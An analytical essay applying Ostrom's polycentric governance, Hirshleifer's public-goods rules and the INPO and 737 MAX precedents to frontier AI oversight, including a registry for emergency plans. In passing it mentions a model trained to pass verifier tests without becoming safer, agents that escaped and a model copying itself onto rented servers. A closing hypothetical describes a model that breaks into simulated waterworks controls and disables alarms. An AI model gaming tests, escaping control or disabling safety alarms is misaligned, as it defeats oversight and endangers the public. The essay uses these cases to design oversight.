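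If a ministry gives ten villages the same rule, and that rule has a 10 percent chance of being ruinous, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten will be ruined. If each village chooses its own rule independently, with the same chance of error, it is very unlikely that all ten will be ruined, but there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will be. A region can live with that risk as long as the damage stays in the village. If one country's bad rule let thieves copy a dangerous AI model, the damage would spread, so the chance of even one failure would matter more.

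In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) argued for acting on climate change at many levels instead of waiting for a treaty. She pointed out that people who cut emissions often benefit locally as well. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and London's charge for driving in the centre also sped up traffic. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised cuts by then.

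She still thought a treaty was necessary, and listed problems with acting separately. Factories can move to places with looser rules, policies can conflict, and some countries will do nothing and let others pay. Certification can be poor. A study of 93 projects that earned credits for cutting emissions found that in most cases the consultants who checked them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Companies can also exploit the rules. Some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerant, and apparently began producing the gas for the credits.

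All these problems have counterparts in AI. For example, a developer could train its model to pass a verifier's tests without making it any safer. Ostrom's main argument applies to some AI oversight tasks better than others. A hospital that checks its AI tools protects its own patients, much as the insulated house saves its owner money. A country that delays a dangerous model bears most of the burden, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Emissions add up, so one city's cut helps even if its neighbour does nothing, but keeping a dangerous model's weights secret helps very little if a developer elsewhere publishes equivalent ones.

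### The sum, the weakest and the best

A public good is something everyone can benefit from, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other cases, in which the amount depends on only the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or only the largest (best-shot). If five countries make efforts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the world gets 30 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule.

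Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives examples of three kinds of global public good. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of every country's emission cuts. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease might still exist. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one successful attempt, whoever made it.

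The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Under the weakest-link rule, if every other country makes an effort of 6, a country that drops to 5 lowers the result to 5 for everyone, including itself. Under the best-shot rule, if one country already makes an effort of 10, another country's 6 adds nothing, so each hopes that somebody else will do the job. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. The asteroid is an exception, because a single country would gain enough from saving itself to pay the whole cost.

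Finding a dangerous ability in an AI model is largely a best-shot task, because one good test is enough if the result reaches everyone who has to act on it. Collecting incident reports is closer to a summation task, since each report adds to what others can learn. Preventing anyone from releasing a catastrophic model is a weakest-link task.

Hirshleifer's result is reassuring about weakest links only if everyone wants the good and can do their part. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and the Resources article doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today. An AI developer may be able to protect everyone but still cut corners because it gains so much by releasing its model first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that coalitions can often address AI risks better than individual companies or countries can. But a coalition helps with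 a weakest-link task only if it includes or can restrain the weakest link.

### What the commons had

The farmers and fishers who governed themselves well usually had several advantages. They suffered if the resource failed. They could see when somebody broke a rule, and a first offence did little damage. They expected to deal with each other for years and had time to correct bad rules.

Frontier AI is most like the commons in that its few leading developers deal with each other repeatedly. They hire each other's staff, buy similar chips and answer to many of the same governments. They also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares them to the owners of nuclear plants, who realised after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that they were "hostages of each other". One careless AI company could likewise bring public anger and strict rules on all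 the others.

Future dealings deter cheating only when the parties expect those dealings to continue. Suppose a developer earns 10 a year as long as it and its rivals follow a safety rule. If it breaks the rule, it gets 40 at once and nothing afterwards, because cooperation ends. If it thinks the arrangement has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, following the rule is worth 100 on average. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, because some company may soon build an AI that ends the race, following the rule is worth 20 and the developer does better by cheating.

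The losses developers would suffer in an AI catastrophe do not make them careful enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both be ruined if either released an unsafe model. Suppose a release costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of going well, and each developer loses 100 if it goes badly. A developer that counts only its own losses will release the model if success is worth more than about 22, which is (10 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.9. Counting the other developer's losses as well raises the figure to about 33. A developer for whom success is worth 30 will therefore release the model, even though the two together should expect a loss. Including losses outside the industry would widen the gap much further.

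AI developers' work is also hard to observe. A farmer can see a neighbour's open water gate, but OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own escaped agents had done. Small first penalties suit many breaches, such as a late report or a skipped test, but they can't deter a company from publishing dangerous model weights, because there may be no second offence to punish. Valencia's irrigators have had centuries to adjust their rules, but AI companies often replace their best model within months.

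### Seven tasks compared

The table applies these conditions to seven tasks. The second column shows which of Hirshleifer's rules best fits each task. "Danger thresholds" are the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model.

| Task | What decides the outcome | Like a commons | Unlike a commons | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for professional use | Sum of efforts | Professionals see many errors and have time to correct them | Patients and clients bear most of the harm | Many professional bodies, under ordinary law |
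| Model testing | Best effort | Testers and developers meet repeatedly | Developers control access | Many testers, with access that a public body guarantees |
| Incident reporting | Sum of efforts | Most incidents are small and offer lessons | Companies can hide them | Many bodies collect reports in one format and must share them |
| Danger thresholds | Weakest effort | Only a few developers have to comply | An error may become visible only in a disaster | One binding minimum, which others may exceed |
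| Security of model weights | Weakest effort | Most developers want to stop thieves | Theft is hard to notice and impossible to undo | One national authority enforces a minimum |
| Release decisions | Weakest effort | Developers share the damage to their reputation | Outsiders bear most of the harm | One national authority has the final say on models above the threshold |
| Emergency halts | Weakest effort | Companies can prepare together | There is no time to negotiate | One authority gives the order, following plans that many have shared |

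The case for a final authority is strongest where one mistake can do irreversible harm to people far away. In the table, a national authority still has the final say on those tasks, because no international body has that power and the United States and China don't want one to have it. National authorities can protect the world from the developer with the weakest safeguards only if every country with frontier developers sets similar minimum standards.

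Oversight of professional use is the easiest to share, though patients still need courts and health regulators that can overrule a medical association. Experts would disagree more about testing. No developer has much reason to pay for a new safety technique that its rivals can copy for free. Trout suggests that governments could require developers to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a jointly owned insurer that would fund safety research for all of them. A single research body might invent better tests, but if all testers relied on those tests, their work would have the same flaws. As a compromise, testers could share a laboratory, as the police departments Ostrom studied did, but choose their own methods.

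Incident reporting has good precedents in nuclear power and aviation, which use it to learn from accidents and near misses. Some of the researchers that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews want to copy these systems for AI. But sharing reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. The Singapore researchers worry that some kinds of incident will persist even though established methods could prevent them.

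Cihon and colleagues warned that a central body's mistakes have higher stakes, which is a serious objection to having one authority set thresholds. Letting other overseers set stricter limits reduces this danger but creates the conflicting rules that companies complain about. Someone who thinks those conflicts do more harm than a mistaken threshold would want a maximum strictness as well as a minimum.

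Release decisions are the most disputed. People who fear that a president would use licences to punish disliked companies may prefer to let developers decide and make them pay for any harm. Insurance could strengthen that system by charging careless companies more, but Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover for accidents. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. If a model did $500 billion of damage, insurers would cover at most 4 percent of it. People who think superintelligence could cause human extinction want an international authority to control training as well as release.

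### Planning for failure

An emergency halt requires quick agreement about who does what, and AI companies have prepared for this less than for other parts of safety. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the companies' policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Developers have committed to adding safeguards or withholding a model when it reaches certain levels of ability. But cloud providers, power companies and governments don't know how a developer would respond in a crisis that spans several fields, and there is no agreed way to escalate an alarm, so they might not seriously discuss these problems until the crisis is under way.

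Mengesha attributes the gap partly to free riding, because a company pays for its own preparations while everyone benefits from them. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to contribute enough money together to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much would be enough, even though they would all have preferred to succeed. AI companies and governments similarly disagree about where the danger begins.

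Mengesha's remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

A developer's plan for a model that copies itself onto rented servers might be to wait for the cloud provider to cut the servers off, while the cloud provider's plan is to wait for the developer to confirm the escape. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave the model running. The registry's staff could notice this and ask both companies to change their plans, then test the new ones in a drill.

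Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger they had set was met. Mengesha cites Ostrom and proposes starting the registry without worldwide agreement, within one country, between two friendly governments or among a few companies, using procedures compatible enough to be linked later.

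Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, that the panel might omit the crisis that actually happens, and that officials might feel safer than they are. Mengesha still thinks an imperfect system now would be better than a perfect one later. That is convincing for scenarios and drills, which are cheap and easy to revise, but less convincing for the halt itself. A filed plan gives nobody the power to shut down a developer that ignores it, and losing a bond may not deter a company that expects to win the race. Many organisations can therefore share the planning, but somebody needs legal authority to order a halt.

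### Nuclear inspectors and the 737 MAX

Two American industries have combined private checking with a government regulator, and the results were very different. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and the government to prescribe strict ones too. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

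The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO teams of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. Each team spent about two weeks at the site and three or four more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

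Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and announced every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The grades also affected insurance costs. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

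Peer pressure worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed it up. The NRC inspects plants itself and can revoke their licences, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Trout reports that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

The safety record since 1979 is good but hard to interpret. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the country has had no nuclear accident since then. If such accidents would otherwise happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of avoiding one for 47 years by luck is about 9 percent, and if they would happen once every 40 years, it is about 30 percent. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so even a convincing record would not show how much INPO contributed. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts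 Institute of Technology provides better evidence because it associated INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns, which are far more common than meltdowns.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. The Deepwater Horizon commission mentioned aviation's private engineering representatives, alongside INPO, as a way to use expertise that a government can't easily hire. Seven years later, the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed the weakness of delegating work this way.

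The 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials decided what training pilots needed without knowing about the change. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had approved much of the design. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

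INPO's visiting inspectors aren't paid by the owner of the plant they inspect, but their own employers would suffer if it had an accident. Boeing's representatives examined their own employer's aircraft while Boeing was competing with Airbus. INPO's inspections supplement the NRC's, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing's people for work its own staff would otherwise have done. The FAA kept final authority over the aircraft but lost some of the knowledge it needed to use that authority well.

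Other regulators partly made up for this. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, European authorities followed a day later, and the FAA acted only on the third day. This is a reason not to give one body alone the power to halt an AI model. A grounded aircraft can fly again next week, so a mistaken halt does much less harm than a mistaken release. A country might therefore let a second body order a halt of a few days, which only the main authority could extend.

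The nuclear system is moving closer to the FAA's. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, and its chair has justified this by pointing to the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Only one of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Membership is voluntary, and some start-ups doubt that a system built around large reactors suits them. Ostrom and colleagues described a similar problem in the commons, where newcomers who arrive quickly may not share the older users' understanding of the resource or its rules.

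AI developers would find INPO's method harder to copy. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an inspector from another company learned little that would help a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. Independent assessors such as METR avoid this problem, but they can't revoke a licence, and no regulator with that power backs them. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, which would be a poor precedent for a technology whose risks fall mainly on people outside the industry.

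### One warning, from assessor to regulator

A hypothetical country has a national AI regulator that can block the release of models above a danger threshold. The regulator assigns several independent assessors to each developer and pays them from a common fee. It also keeps a registry of emergency plans and has agreed to exchange warnings with some foreign regulators.

Nine days before a planned release, one assessor finds that in six of 400 trials the new model broke into the controls of a simulated waterworks and switched off the alarms. The assessor tells the developer, whose engineers know the model best and can start looking for the cause that evening. The law also requires the assessor to send the evidence to the regulator within 24 hours, so the developer can't keep the finding private. The assessor uses its power to pause the release for ten days.

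A real waterworks is already trying out an early version of the model. It follows the emergency plan it filed a year ago, disconnecting the model and returning to manual control the same afternoon, without waiting for a national order. The regulator warns the cloud companies to be ready in case it has to order a wider halt.

The regulator asks two other assessors to investigate. One repeats the trials and gets the same behaviour five times in 400. The other examines the model's internal workings and finds nothing unusual. If the regulator had employed only the second assessor, it would have approved the model. A review panel looks at all the evidence, and the regulator refuses the release. The developer can appeal, but the refusal stands while a court considers the appeal. If the regulator had ignored the warning, the assessor who raised it could have taken the evidence to a parliamentary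 committee after three days.

Two weeks later the developer submits a corrected model, which behaves well in all 400 trials. This isn't enough, because a model that still misbehaved 0.75 percent of the time, half the original rate, would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 400. The regulator asks for 4,000 more trials, and the model passes those too. The regulator then allows the release but bars the model from controlling critical infrastructure until it has been in ordinary use for six months.

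In the meantime the regulator has sent the test to every other developer in the country, and two of them find the same fault in their own models. The association of water engineers writes stricter rules on which AI systems may operate pumps and alarms. The regulator also sends a warning abroad, rated on a severity scale that all its partners use. One foreign regulator orders a developer to run the test before its next release. Another country has joined the exchange of warnings but has no power over releases. A developer there reads the warning, decides its own model is different, and releases the model the next morning.
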